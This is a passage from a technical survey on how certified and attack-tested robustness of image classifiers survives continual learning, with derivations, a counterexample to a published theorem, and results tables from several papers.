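Bounding the difference between the logits directly restores the certificate after update C. The difference equals the second hidden neuron, whose lower bound is 0.4, so the certified margin returns to its original value of 0.4. This works only because the two matrices are the last two layers. With one more identity layer after them, the direct bound also gives $1.4 - 1.6 = -0.2$.

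Mao and colleagues proved that, for two linear layers, IBP is exact if and only if, for every input and every output, all routes through the hidden neurons contribute with the same sign. Update C breaks this condition because the second input reaches the first logit by two routes, with weights $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. The true effect is zero, but IBP adds the absolute values and gets 1. This doubles the radius of the logit, so the tightness falls from 1 to 1/2.

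A proof failure can also develop gradually. If the first layer rotates its input by an angle $\varphi$ and the second rotates it back, the margin from separate bounds is $0.4 - 0.6\sin 2\varphi$ for angles up to 45 degrees. It reaches zero at about 21 degrees, even though the logits on the box never change.

In larger networks the tightness depends strongly on the training loss, as these values from Mao and colleagues show for one small convolutional network on CIFAR-10:

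| Training | Radius 2/255 | Radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD attacks | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| SABR | 0.182 | 0.950 |
| IBP | 0.803 | 0.977 |

An ordinary classification loss has no term that keeps the bounds tight. If a network learns its first task with IBP training and later tasks without it, some proofs on the first task will therefore probably fail even where the network remains robust. IBP training on the later tasks may help, but the loss is computed only on the new images, and in a ReLU network the tightness of the bounds varies from input to input.

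A network trained on one verifier's bounds is often easy to verify only with that verifier, so Gowal and colleagues compared training methods with an exact solver. After an update, it makes sense to run a tighter verifier on the images that IBP no longer certifies. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) describes how this can save time by starting branch and bound from the case splits that worked for the old network, with some modifications. The verifier must still prove every case for the new weights.

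### Losses that average accuracy hides

Update B did not change the clean logits, and the same thing can happen to many images at once. For clean accuracy, *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) introduced a count of negative flips, which are inputs that the old model labelled correctly and the new one labels wrongly. The change in accuracy, like backward transfer, is a net figure, so it can hide many negative flips. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) argues that smaller margins make negative flips more likely, because a slight shift of the decision boundary is then enough to cause one. A certified margin is never larger than the clean margin, so it usually takes a smaller change to lose the certificate than to flip the label.

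In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) extended the count to robustness. A robustness negative flip is an image on which an attack fails against the old model but succeeds against the new one, with the attack run separately on each model. The definition includes images whose clean label also flipped, but these were rare.

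Seven published CIFAR-10 classifiers trained to resist attacks were tested on 2,000 images at radius 8/255. Replacing a model with a more robust one still caused robustness negative flips, where an image loses its robustness, on roughly 2% to 6% of the images. In one replacement, accuracy under attack rose from 58.45% to 59.35%, with 144 images gaining robustness and 126 losing it.

Preserving clean predictions can make this worse. The method from *Positive-Congruent Training* trains the new model to match the old one's logits, especially on images that the old one classified correctly. In one experiment by Angioni and colleagues, it cut the clean error from 15.48% to 5.35%, with negative flips on 1.12% of the images. But the error under attack rose from 44.05% to 84.05%, and 40.35% of the images lost their robustness. The method matched logits only on unperturbed images, so the loss did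 not constrain the new model's logits elsewhere in the boxes around them.

These experiments replaced or fine-tuned models on the same ten classes, with no new task. They also tested robustness with attacks, so some images counted as robust before the update may not have been, and the figures do not include proof failures.

### Verified accuracy over time and certificate retention

For a sequence of tasks, the accuracy table $R_{i,j}$ has a direct counterpart for certificates. Let $C_{t,s}$ be the set of test images from task $s$ that the model classifies correctly and IBP certifies after the model has learned task $t$. With $N_s$ test images in task $s$, the verified accuracy on task $s$ after task $t$ is

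$$V_{t,s} = \frac{|C_{t,s}|}{N_s}, \qquad s \le t.$$

Each row of the table describes the model at one stage, and each column follows one task over time. The weights a hypernetwork generates for task $s$ can change whenever it learns another task, so its table needs updating too. The entries are comparable only if the radius and the verifier stay the same throughout.

*SHIELD* uses a stricter definition, under which a learner is certifiably robust up to time $t$ only if every training image from tasks 1 to $t$ has a positive certified margin under the current weights. A single uncertified image violates this definition, so a table of percentages is more informative for real classifiers.

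Certificate retention follows individual images. It is the share of the images certified just after their task that still have a certificate after task $t$:

$$K_{t,s} = \frac{|C_{s,s} \cap C_{t,s}|}{|C_{s,s}|}.$$

Take an invented first task with 100 test images:

| | After task 1 | After task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95% | 94% |
| Attack accuracy | 88% | 86% |
| Verified accuracy | 80% | 72% |

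Suppose 66 of the 80 certified images keep their certificates, so retention is $66/80 = 82.5\%$. Of the other 14, three are label failures, five are robustness failures and six are proof failures. Six images that had no certificate gain one, which brings the total to 72.

Backward transfer computed from clean accuracy is −1 point, which misses most of the damage. Clean accuracy reflects only label failures, and these are partly offset by two other images that the model now classifies correctly. Attack accuracy also reflects robustness failures if the attack finds them, but not proof failures. Verified accuracy reflects all three, but it drops by only eight points because six new certificates offset part of the loss. Retention is the only one of these metrics that counts all 14 lost certificates.

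The table of verified accuracy does place limits on retention:

$$\frac{\max(0,\; V_{s,s} + V_{t,s} - 1)}{V_{s,s}} \;\le\; K_{t,s} \;\le\; \min\!\Big(1, \frac{V_{t,s}}{V_{s,s}}\Big).$$

In the example, retention must lie between 65% and 90%. The width of this range depends on the dataset. If verified accuracy is 98% before and after an update, as it could be on MNIST at a small radius, retention is at least 97.9%. If it is 35% both times, a typical figure for CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, retention could be anything from 0% to 100%, because the images certified after the update could be the same as before or entirely different.

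Retention is uninformative without the initial verified accuracy. A network that certifies one image and keeps that certificate has a retention of 100%.

### How many certificates survive ordinary retraining

Pham and Sun (2024), in *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, counted how many certificates still held after further training. They split the ten classes of MNIST and of CIFAR-10 into five pairs and trained on one pair after another, adding neurons each time. They certified 25 test images after the first pair and checked them again after each later pair. For verification they used DeepPoly, whose linear bounds are tighter than IBP's. One version of the training used only new data, and another also used 20% of the old data.

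| Classes learned | MNIST, new data only | MNIST, with old data | CIFAR-10, new data only | CIFAR-10, with old data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 0 | 22 | 0 | 18 |
| 6 | 0 | 24 | 0 | 15 |
| 8 | 0 | 24 | 0 | 17 |
| 10 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 8 |

Without old data, every certificate disappeared at the first retraining. These were probably label failures, because accuracy on the four MNIST classes was 48.1%, about what a network would score if it classified only the two new digits correctly. On CIFAR-10 with old data, the number of certificates fell from 17 to 8 at the last step, while average accuracy barely changed, from 46.1% to 45.8%. The counts do not separate the kinds of failure, so some of the nine images that lost certificates may still be robust.

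On MNIST, a few images lost their certificates and regained them at a later stage, so retention can rise as well as fall.

More certificates survived when the new data resembled the old. Pham and Sun retrained 42 small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each previously proven never to give one particular piece of advice in a specified situation. The property still held in 37 of them. A classifier of census data kept all ten of its fairness certificates, which guarantee that changing a person's gender does not change the prediction. Pham and Sun conjecture that the similarity of the data is the main factor, though these properties also differ from image robustness in other ways.

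The images used to measure retention should play no part in later training. Pham and Sun's own method, which trains on points sampled from the certified boxes, preserved all 25 MNIST certificates through the whole sequence. Final accuracy was 64.4% on the digit 0, 78.1% on the digit 1 and 0.0% on the digits 2 to 7. The preserved certificates show that the method protected the chosen images, but they are a poor estimate of what happened to other images, even those from the same two classes.

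### Why new tasks change sensitive weights

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, found that updates for a new task point disproportionately towards the few directions in which the old task's loss rises fastest. They call this adversarial alignment, although it involves no attacker and no perturbed images. The alignment is surprising because a network has so many weights that one might expect training on unrelated data to change mostly those that matter little to old tasks.

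Their measure uses the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the old loss with respect to the weights. For a weight update $h$ in a network with $d$ weights, the alignment is

$$\alpha = \frac{h^\top H h \,/\, \|h\|^2}{\operatorname{tr}(H)/d}.$$

Alignment is the curvature of the old loss along the update divided by the average curvature over all directions. A random update has an expected alignment of 1. If the loss curves in only one of 1,000 directions and the update points that way, the alignment is 1,000.

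When training on the old task has reached a minimum, the loss does not change to first order, and the second-order term gives

$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta + h) - L_{\text{old}}(\theta) \;\approx\; \tfrac12\,\alpha\,\|h\|^2\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(H)}{d}.$$

An alignment of 1,000 therefore makes the increase about 1,000 times as large as a random update of the same length would.

Peng and colleagues tested three types of network on the first two of ten tasks made by splitting CIFAR-100. They also tested two very different tasks, classifying photographs and then judging the sentiment of sentences, and a synthetic pair that used MNIST images for the first task and a random rotation of them for the second. Nearly 10% of the update's squared length lay in the 0.06% of directions with the highest curvature, about 170 times the share expected by chance. The alignment was around 1,000. Random weight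 changes of the same size caused negligible forgetting.

Since the effect persists when the data are unrelated, they looked for its cause in the old weights, which both tasks share. Training tends to make weight matrices nearly low-rank, meaning that they pass on signals in only a few directions. The old task's curvature and the new task's gradients both depend on products of these matrices, so both end up concentrated in the same small subspace. For a linear network with $L$ layers and $n$ inputs, they derive the approximate lower bound

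$$\alpha \;\gtrsim\; \frac{d}{2n\,\operatorname{erank}\!\big(\Sigma^{2(1-1/L)}\big)},$$

where $\Sigma$ contains the singular values of the old task's input-output correlation and erank is a smoothed version of the rank. With one layer the bound is 1/2, so it predicts no alignment. With two layers, 784 inputs and a correlation of rank 10, it is at least 78. Experiments with linear networks showed the same jump between one layer and two.

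Gradient projection reduced the alignment from around 1,000 to around 100. The rest remains because the method ignores gradients that flow back from the output, so Peng and colleagues added a second projection, called backGP, to remove it. On CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, they combined backGP with an existing projection method, GPM, and a regulariser that helps the network learn new tasks. Average accuracy rose from 77.56% to 89.75%, and backward transfer improved from −14.89 to −0.35 points.

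The theory covers only the first training step of linear networks, with a new task made by randomly rotating the old data. The experiments go beyond this setting, but they measure only the old task's training loss on unperturbed inputs and its test accuracy, not certificates. A large alignment still suggests that many certificates will disappear, because a sharp rise in the old task's loss usually comes with misclassified inputs.

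A small alignment does not guarantee that certificates survive an update. If the old task consists of the single input $(2,1)$, update B has an alignment of exactly zero, because moving the row along $(2,-4)$ leaves the logits, and hence the loss, unchanged. The update still lowers the certified margin by 1.7 and makes the network attackable. A direct test would replace the clean loss in the Hessian with the worst-case loss from IBP training. The result is hard to predict, because IBP multiplies the absolute values of the weights, and taking absolute values can greatly increase the rank of a low-rank matrix.

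## Conditions under which a certificate survives

A certificate with a large margin should survive a small update. *SHIELD* formalizes this in a theorem, but the theorem is false as stated. Correcting it gives two separate conditions, one for robustness itself and one for the IBP certificate.

### The theorem and its faulty step

In SHIELD, a hypernetwork generates separate weights for each task. When it learns a further task, the weights it generates for an earlier task change from $\theta$ to $\theta + h$. The largest resulting change in any logit on the unperturbed image $x$ is

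$$\Delta(x,h) = \max_j \big|z_j(x;\theta+h) - z_j(x;\theta)\big| .$$

According to Theorem 3.1 of the paper, an image with certified margin $M(x;\theta) > 0$ keeps its certificate if $\Delta(x,h) \le \tfrac12 M(x;\theta)$. The factor of one half is there because the correct logit can fall by $\Delta$ while a rival logit rises by $\Delta$.

The proof in *SHIELD* has three steps:

1. On the image $x$, each new logit lies within its old IBP range widened by $\Delta$ at both ends.
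2. The new certified margin is therefore at least $M(x;\theta) - 2\Delta$.
3. By assumption this number is positive, so the certificate survives.

The first step is correct because the old logit lies in the old range and moves by at most $\Delta$. The second step does not follow, because the new certified margin depends on the new IBP bounds. Those bounds have to cover every input in the box, while the first step concerns only the input at the centre of the box.

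Update B from the previous section is a counterexample. It leaves both logits at $(2,1)$ unchanged, so $\Delta = 0$ and the theorem's condition holds, but the image loses both its certificate and its robustness.

A smaller fraction than one half would not help. Replacing the first row $(1,0)$ with $(1+c, -2c)$, which gives update B when $c = 2$, leaves the logits at $(2,1)$ unchanged for every $c$. $\Delta$ is therefore always zero, and the condition holds however small a fraction of the margin it allows. But the certified margin shrinks to $0.4 - 0.9c$ for small $c$ and reaches zero at $c \approx 0.44$.

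Another, smaller error is that the theorem permits $\Delta$ to equal half the margin, but the third step requires it to be strictly less. For instance, lowering the first logit of the example by 0.2 and raising the second by 0.2 makes the two logits tie at $(1.7,1.3)$.

If the inequality is strict, the condition guarantees that the network still labels the unperturbed image correctly. The clean margin is at least as large as the certified margin, so a change of less than half the certified margin cannot reverse the order of the clean logits.

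### Two conditions that work

The counterexample, the two conditions below and the layer-by-layer bound after them are this text's own derivations, not published results.

The first condition protects robustness itself. Let $D$ be the largest change in any logit at any input in the box:

$$D = \max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} \max_j \big|z_j(x';\theta+h) - z_j(x';\theta)\big| .$$

If $D < \tfrac12 M(x;\theta)$, the updated network gives every input in the box the correct label. For every permitted $x'$ and every wrong class $j$,

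$$z_y(x';\theta+h) - z_j(x';\theta+h) \;\ge\; z_y(x';\theta) - z_j(x';\theta) - 2D \;\ge\; M(x;\theta) - 2D \;>\; 0 .$$

The same proof works with the true worst-case margin in place of $M$. That margin is at least as large, so it can allow larger updates, but it is harder to compute.

The second condition protects the IBP certificate. Let $S$ be the largest movement among the bounds that enter the certified margin, namely the lower bound of the correct logit and the upper bounds of the others. If $S < \tfrac12 M(x;\theta)$, the certificate survives, because the lower bound falls by at most $S$ and the highest upper bound rises by at most $S$:

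$$M(x;\theta+h) \;\ge\; M(x;\theta) - 2S \;>\; 0 .$$

The conditions yield different results for the small network. Half the original margin is 0.2. A new update, D, replaces the second logit $h_2$ with $2 - h_2$.

| Update | Logit change at $x$ | Largest logit change in the box, $D$ | Largest bound movement, $S$ | New certified margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| B | 0 | 1.8 | 1.7 | −1.3 |
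| C | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| D | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |

All four updates satisfy the condition in *SHIELD*, but B and C lose the certificate. Update C meets only the first condition, because the network computes the same logits as before but the bounds widen. Update D meets only the second. It reverses the second logit within its range $[0.7, 1.3]$, so individual inputs get quite different logits but the bounds do not change. Neither condition implies the other, although a surviving certificate always implies robustness.

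The movements can add up over several updates. If each new task moves the bounds by at most 0.03, a margin of 0.4 is safe for six tasks, since $6 \times 0.03 = 0.18$ is less than half the margin. A seventh task could bring the total to 0.21, which is more than half. The certificate may well survive, since some movements are harmless or cancel out, but the condition no longer guarantees it.

### Bounding the movement layer by layer

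To apply either condition without recomputing every bound, one needs to know how far a given weight change can move the logits. Suppose an update changes a layer from $W, b$ to $\tilde W = W + \Delta W$ and $\tilde b = b + \Delta b$. The box entering the layer had centre $m$ and radius $r$ before the update, and has centre $\tilde m$ and radius $\tilde r$ after it. For each entering neuron, let $e$ be the larger of the movements of its two bounds. The bounds are $m \pm r$, so

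$$e = |\tilde m - m| + |\tilde r - r| .$$

The centre and the radius of the outgoing box change by

$$\tilde W(\tilde m - m) + \Delta W\,m + \Delta b \qquad\text{and}\qquad |\tilde W|(\tilde r - r) + \big(|\tilde W| - |W|\big)\,r .$$

Adding the sizes of these changes, and using the fact that $|\tilde W|$ and $|W|$ differ by at most $|\Delta W|$, gives

$$e_{\text{out}} \;\le\; |\tilde W|\,e \;+\; |\Delta W\,m + \Delta b| \;+\; |\Delta W|\,r .$$

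ReLU, sigmoid and tanh never increase the distance between two numbers, so the bound still holds after the activation. Since $e$ is zero at the input, applying the rule to each layer in turn gives a limit for every logit. The certificate survives if all these limits are below half the margin.

The first term carries movement forward from earlier layers. The second is the change at the centre of the box, and the third covers the rest of the box. In the first layer the centre is the image itself, so a test on the unperturbed image can detect the second term, and gradient projection sets it to zero for the old images. Neither the test nor the projection controls the third term, which the theorem in *SHIELD* omits. This term can be substantial. With 784 pixels and a radius of 0.1, changing each weight of a first-layer neuron by 0.001 makes it 0.078.

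The same rule bounds the logit change at each input. Any value entering the layer has the form $m + d$ with $|d| \le r$, so the changed weights alter the output by at most the second and third terms, and the first term again carries earlier changes forward. One calculation can therefore establish both conditions.

For update A, the rule gives exactly 0.13. For update B it gives 1.8, which is also the true value of $D$. For update C it gives limits of 1.9 and 2.2 even though no logit changes, because taking absolute values removes the cancellation between the two layers' changes. The limits get looser with depth. In the ten-layer network of rotations described earlier, each layer can multiply the limit by $\sqrt2$, so the limit for an equal movement in both first-layer neurons grows about 23-fold by the output.

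*ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) uses a closely related rule to compare a network with a compressed version of itself. It also adds the effect of changed weights to the difference carried over from earlier layers, but keeps the signs, so opposite changes can cancel. Analysing the two networks separately and subtracting their output ranges gives loose bounds. For two identical copies of the example network, this method bounds the difference in the first logit by $[-0.6, 0.6]$, although the true difference is zero.

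Paulsen and colleagues compared a small network with a copy whose weights were rounded to whole numbers. Subtracting the two networks' output ranges put the difference between their outputs between $-25.76$ and 22.93. Tracking the difference layer by layer through both networks narrowed this to between $-0.53$ and 6.81. Their tool, ReluDiff, proved 745 of 842 benchmark properties, while no competing tool proved more than 413. If a tool like ReluDiff showed that every logit changes by less than half the margin throughout the box, the first condition would hold and the image would provably remain robust, but IBP might still fail to certify it.

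When the old image and the new weights are both available, rerunning the verifier, as Pham and Sun did, is simpler than any of these methods and gives the new margin directly. The layer-by-layer rule is more useful for deciding how large an update to allow.

### Reusing parts of an old proof

*Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) reuses the ranges stored from an earlier proof. Suppose the old proof enclosed the values after layer $k$ in a set $S_k$. The proof still holds for the updated network if each new layer maps every point of $S_{k-1}$ into $S_k$ and the last layer produces only safe outputs. Each check involves one layer, so the checks can all run in parallel.

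Update A passes because it changes only the last layer and leaves the first logit above the second. Update B fails at the first layer, where the range $[0, 4.1]$ does not fit inside the old range $[1.7, 2.3]$. Update C fails there too, but Cheng and Yan also allow several layers to count as a single block, and an exact check of both layers together shows that update C is harmless. If the two changed layers belonged to a longer network, the rest of the old proof could still be used.

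One test of the approach used a network that steers a one-tenth-scale model vehicle. The input region was based on the smallest and largest neuron values recorded over the whole dataset, plus a buffer, so later checks needed no individual images. The safety property still held after each of four rounds of fine-tuning. With the checks running in parallel, verification took 37.52%, 4.19%, 4.68% and 8.52% of the original time.

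This is encouraging for small adjustments to one task, but the network never learned a second task. With classifiers, it is also harder to avoid storing images. A box large enough to contain every handwritten 3 would also contain other digits, so no single label would be correct for the whole box. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) approaches this problem by comparing two networks using a property that accounts for their confidence. The method gives guarantees for large parts of the input space instead of small regions around chosen inputs.

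The reverse approach is to fix a range for each weight and prove, before the update, that the property holds for all weights in those ranges. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) uses this approach to reuse output ranges, and Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use it to certify model updates. A later section covers these weight ranges, called weight boxes.

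### What the figures in *SHIELD* measure

In *SHIELD*, Krukowski and colleagues checked their theorem's condition, with strict inequality, on trained networks. For images certified after training on their own task, they measured how much the logits had changed by the end of the task sequence and counted how often the change was less than half the margin. They report the results as percentages averaged over five random seeds.

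| Benchmark | Average over tasks 1–9 | Lowest task | Highest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 97.70 | 96.83 | 98.73 |
| Rotated MNIST | 95.63 | 91.95 | 98.34 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 99.00 | 95.21 | 100.00 |

The age of a task made little difference. On Permuted MNIST, the figure was 97.67% for the first task after nine more tasks, and 98.73% for the ninth task after one more.

These percentages do not measure certificate retention, although the paper describes them as the percentages of samples that remain robustly classified. They can overstate retention, because an image can meet the condition and still lose its certificate, as in update B. They can also understate it, because an image can fail the condition and keep its certificate. For example, doubling both logits of the small network changes the first logit by 2, far more than the permitted 0.2, but raises the certified margin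 from 0.4 to 0.8.

The figures establish that at least 97.70%, 95.63% and 99.00% of the initially certified images still receive the correct label when unperturbed. This is good evidence against forgetting on these images. The table does not give the number of images certified at the start, so a score of 100% could be based on many images or only a few.

A histogram in the same supplement compares the logit change with half the certified margin, and nearly all the ratios are well below 1. As printed, however, the formula uses the margin at the final weights. The histogram would therefore omit the most important images, those that lost their certificates, because a zero or negative margin gives no ratio that can be plotted on its logarithmic axis.

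To measure retention instead, one would regenerate the weights for each earlier task after training on the last task, then rerun IBP at the same radius on the test images it certified just after training on that earlier task. Checking an image at both points takes about as much computation as four forward passes. The PGD attack in *SHIELD* runs for 100 iterations, each with a forward and a backward pass, so the retention test would add little computation to the experiments.

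Krukowski and colleagues argue that enforcing their condition during training would take too much computation, especially without the old data. They rely instead on a penalty that discourages changes to the weights generated for earlier tasks. The corrected conditions give this argument some support. For a first-layer neuron with $n$ inputs, the third term of the layer-by-layer rule satisfies

$$\epsilon \sum_i |\Delta W_i| \;\le\; \epsilon\sqrt{n}\,\|\Delta W\|_2 ,$$

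where $\Delta W$ is the change in that neuron's weights. With 784 pixels and the radius of 0.01 used in training on Permuted MNIST, this is at most 0.28 times the length of the weight change. A strong enough penalty therefore limits the movement across the whole box, not just at its centre. But the penalty is one term in a loss that also rewards learning the new task, so it guarantees no particular limit, and the effect on the logits still grows through the later layers.

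### Frozen weights

If an earlier task's network does not change, its certificates survive. The same weights, image, radius and verifier give the same bounds and so the same certified margin. Retention is therefore 100% however many tasks follow, even for images with tiny margins.

For a certificate to survive, everything that affects the network's output has to stay fixed, not only the trained weights. Batch normalisation, for example, rescales each neuron's values using a mean and a standard deviation, which at test time are usually running averages collected during training. If all tasks share these averages, training on a new task can change an old classifier even if its weights are frozen.

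Suppose the small network divides its first hidden neuron by a standard deviation of 1, and a new task raises that deviation to 1.5. The clean logits become 1.33 and 1, so the label is still correct. But the first logit's range becomes $[1.13, 1.53]$, the certified margin falls to $-0.17$, and the network misclassifies the input $(1.7, 1.3)$.

The interval version of batch normalisation in *SHIELD* computes the mean and variance from the lower and upper bounds of a whole batch together, so these statistics depend on the perturbation radius and on the other images in the batch. A certificate lasts only if each task has its own fixed statistics and the network uses them for both the bounds and its ordinary predictions.

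Freezing a task's input to a hypernetwork does not guarantee that the task's certificate survives either. SHIELD freezes each earlier task's embedding, the short vector that identifies the task, but the hypernetwork's own weights continue to change, and so do the weights it generates. Preserving the certificate exactly would require storing the generated weights.

For the short sequences in these experiments, storing a frozen copy of each task's network would take less memory than the hypernetwork, although a hypernetwork is meant to avoid storing a network for every task. In a reduced version of SHIELD for Permuted MNIST, the hypernetwork's last hidden layer has 50 units, so a fully connected output layer needs at least 50 weights for each weight it generates. With 2.8 million learnable parameters in the whole system, each generated network has at most 56,000 weights. Ten frozen copies would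 need at most 560,000, a fifth of the hypernetwork's size. The same calculation for the reduced Split CIFAR-100 version, with 5.6 million parameters, gives at most 1.12 million for ten copies. The hypernetwork would start to save memory only at around 50 tasks.

Other methods freeze parts of one larger network. Progressive Neural Networks expand the network as tasks arrive, so memory grows with the number of tasks. PackNet keeps the network's size fixed and repeatedly prunes it to free weights for new tasks, so each new task has less capacity. Old certificates survive in either design only if the parts trained later do not affect the old task's output.

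If tasks share their early layers and differ only in the last one, freezing the shared layers and each old output layer also preserves the certificates exactly. If the shared layers stay frozen but an old output layer changes, the interval bounds up to that layer remain valid and only the step through the output layer needs recomputing. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* includes an algorithm for this case.

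All of this assumes that the model is given each image's task. A frozen certificate proves that the correct class scores higher than the other classes in its own task. It does not prove that the model will select the right task's network, or that the correct class will score higher than classes introduced later.

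## Robustness under attack across task sequences, without certificates

Most studies of robust continual learning train one shared network on all tasks and report accuracy under attack instead of computing certificates. This accuracy is only an upper bound on robustness, but it shows how quickly robustness declines and which remedies slow the decline.

### Ordinary continual learners under attack

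In *Susceptibility of Continual Learning Against Adversarial Attacks*, Khan, Zaidi and colleagues (2022) attacked eight established methods on MNIST, covering all three continual learning settings. None of the methods included a defence. The attacks were FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner, which searches for the smallest change that alters the label. In the class-incremental setting, they tested iCaRL, a method that stores a few representative images of each class. Its accuracy fell from 90.4% on clean images to 0.5% under FGSM, 3.7% under PGD and 0.1% under Carlini-Wagner.

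The paper's captions call these last three figures reductions in accuracy, but such small reductions would contradict its conclusions. Reading them as remaining accuracy also explains the 10.0% reported when the Carlini-Wagner attack tried to get every image classified as one chosen digit, because about 10% of the images already show that digit.

Khan and colleagues also found that older tasks were easier to attack than recent ones. But they do not state the attack radius, and a large enough perturbation can turn any digit into another.

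In *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner*, Mi, Tang and colleagues (2023) split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes and attacked the trained networks with 20 steps of PGD at a radius of 8/255. Experience replay (ER) with 5,120 randomly stored images reached 83.34% clean accuracy in the class-incremental setting, but only 0.08% under attack. A network trained on all ten classes at once reached 91.81% clean accuracy and 0.00% under attack. Ordinary training therefore produces this fragility even without sequential learning.

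### Why robustness on earlier tasks fades

The standard defence is adversarial training, which replaces the training images with attacked versions. Mi and colleagues combined it with several methods for learning the five tasks. The table gives final accuracies in per cent, with PGD again at 8/255.

| Adversarial training on | Clean, class-incremental | PGD, class-incremental | Clean, task-incremental | PGD, task-incremental |
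|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 19.34 | 15.65 | 65.33 | 27.71 |
| New data and 200 stored images | 28.18 | 17.86 | 84.49 | 44.30 |
| New data and 5,120 stored images | 61.88 | 27.28 | 91.24 | 56.59 |
| All tasks at once | 79.33 | 50.93 | 94.80 | 74.63 |

Defending only the current task does not protect the earlier ones. In the task-incremental setting without stored images, accuracy under attack on earlier tasks fell by an average of 54.56 points from its best value, compared with 34.43 points for clean accuracy.

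Adversarial training also makes a network forget more on clean images. With 200 stored images, it lowered class-incremental clean accuracy from 48.80% to 28.18%. Mi and colleagues trace this to the logits of old classes, as does *Enhancing Robustness in Incremental Learning with Adversarial Training* (Cho, Lee and Kim, 2023). An attack on a new image raises the logits of wrong classes, which often belong to earlier tasks, and training has to push those logits back down. With the cross-entropy loss, the gradient on a wrong class's logit equals the probability the network gives that class. Suppose a new image has a logit of 2 for its own class and 0 for an old class. The old class then has a probability of 0.12. If an attack moves both logits to 1, the probability rises to 0.5 and the gradient becomes about four times as large. Over thousands of such images, the network learns to give old classes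 low logits, even on images that belong to them.

With a small memory, the network also overfits to the few old images it sees. Mi and colleagues found that its input gradients pointed in quite different directions from those of a network trained adversarially on all tasks at once. As a result, the attacks generated during training are poor examples of those the network will face. The gradients differed less with a larger memory.

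### Choosing and using stored images

Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Continual Learning*, try to preserve the boundaries between old and new classes. Their method, Task-Aware Boundary Augmentation (TABA), first collects the training images that the network misclassified under attack in the previous pass through the data. It then blends an old image $x_o$ from this collection with a new one $x_n$, and blends their labels in the same proportion:

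$$\bar x = \lambda x_o + (1-\lambda)x_n, \qquad \bar y = \lambda y_o + (1-\lambda) y_n, \qquad 0.45 \le \lambda \le 0.55 .$$

The network trains on attacked versions of both the original images and these blends. Each blend combines one old image with one new image, which partly offsets the shortage of old data.

The tests were class-incremental, with five stages and a memory of 2,000 images. The PGD attacks had a radius of 8/255, and the paper gives no separate radius for AutoAttack. Accuracies on CIFAR-10 are in per cent.

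| Method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL, no defence | 67.17 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| iCaRL with adversarial training | 60.36 | 36.83 | 16.71 |
| The same, also storing images near the boundary | 66.52 | 36.91 | 10.88 |
| The same, with ordinary blending (Mixup) | 46.96 | 33.11 | 20.36 |
| TABA | 65.97 | 38.41 | 19.74 |

TABA improved on plain adversarial training by 1.6 points under PGD and 3.0 under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, with 20 classes per stage, the gains were 2.0 and 1.2 points. Mixup, which blends any two images in any proportion, was slightly more robust than TABA under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, but its clean accuracy was 19 points lower.

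Storing images near the decision boundary did not appear to reduce accuracy under PGD, but it lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by almost six points. TABA avoids this loss by storing typical images and using boundary images only for blending.

Mi and colleagues go further and exclude vulnerable images from the memory. During training they run ten steps of PGD on each image, count the steps at which the attack succeeds, and store only images with a count below five. They also correct the excessive push on old logits. During training, they subtract from the logit of class $i$ the value

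$$v_i = -\log\frac{n_i}{\sum_j n_j} - \alpha_i ,$$

where $n_i$ is the number of images of that class in the memory and the current data, and $\alpha_i$ is a tunable constant. Rare classes get a larger deduction. With 100 stored images per old class, 5,000 images per new class and the same $\alpha_i$ for all, the odds of an old class relative to a new one fall by a factor of 50. The push on its logit shrinks accordingly. At test time the logits are left alone.

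They tested both changes on top of ER with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. On CIFAR-10 with 200 stored images, class-incremental clean accuracy rose from 22.42% to 43.34%. Accuracy under attack rose much less, from 15.72% to 19.85% under PGD and from 15.53% to 18.35% under AutoAttack. In the task-incremental setting, accuracy under PGD rose from 51.33% to 59.41%. On Split Tiny-ImageNet, with 200 classes in ten tasks and 200 stored images, class-incremental accuracy under AutoAttack was about 2% with or without the changes.

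In *Robustness-Preserving Lifelong Learning via Dataset Condensation*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2023) propose DERPLL, a method that looks for a small subset of images to store such that a network trained only on them would have a low loss on the full data. Checking every subset is infeasible, so they give each image a weight between 0 and 1, adjust the weights by gradient descent, and keep the images with the highest weights.

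When the next task arrives, DERPLL trains adversarially on the new data and adds a penalty on the stored images:

$$0.1\,\Big[\,d(x) + \max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} d(x')\,\Big],$$

where $d$ measures how much the new network's probabilities differ from the old network's. The maximum resembles $D$ in the corrected robustness condition of the previous section, the largest logit change anywhere in the box. But an attack can only find a large change, not prove that no larger one exists, so the penalty gives no guarantee even for the stored images.

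The experiments used CIFAR-10 split into five tasks, 100 stored images per class and a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. Averaged over the tasks, final accuracy under attack was 63.7% with DERPLL, 61.5% with an earlier selection method and 60.7% with randomly chosen images. The table tracks results on three tasks under DERPLL, in per cent.

| | Clean, just after learning | Clean, after task 5 | PGD, just after learning | PGD, after task 5 |
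|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 2 | 97.55 | 84.35 | 87.20 | 63.70 |
| Task 3 | 95.10 | 87.75 | 86.00 | 75.35 |
| Task 4 | 77.00 | 76.40 | 63.25 | 56.80 |

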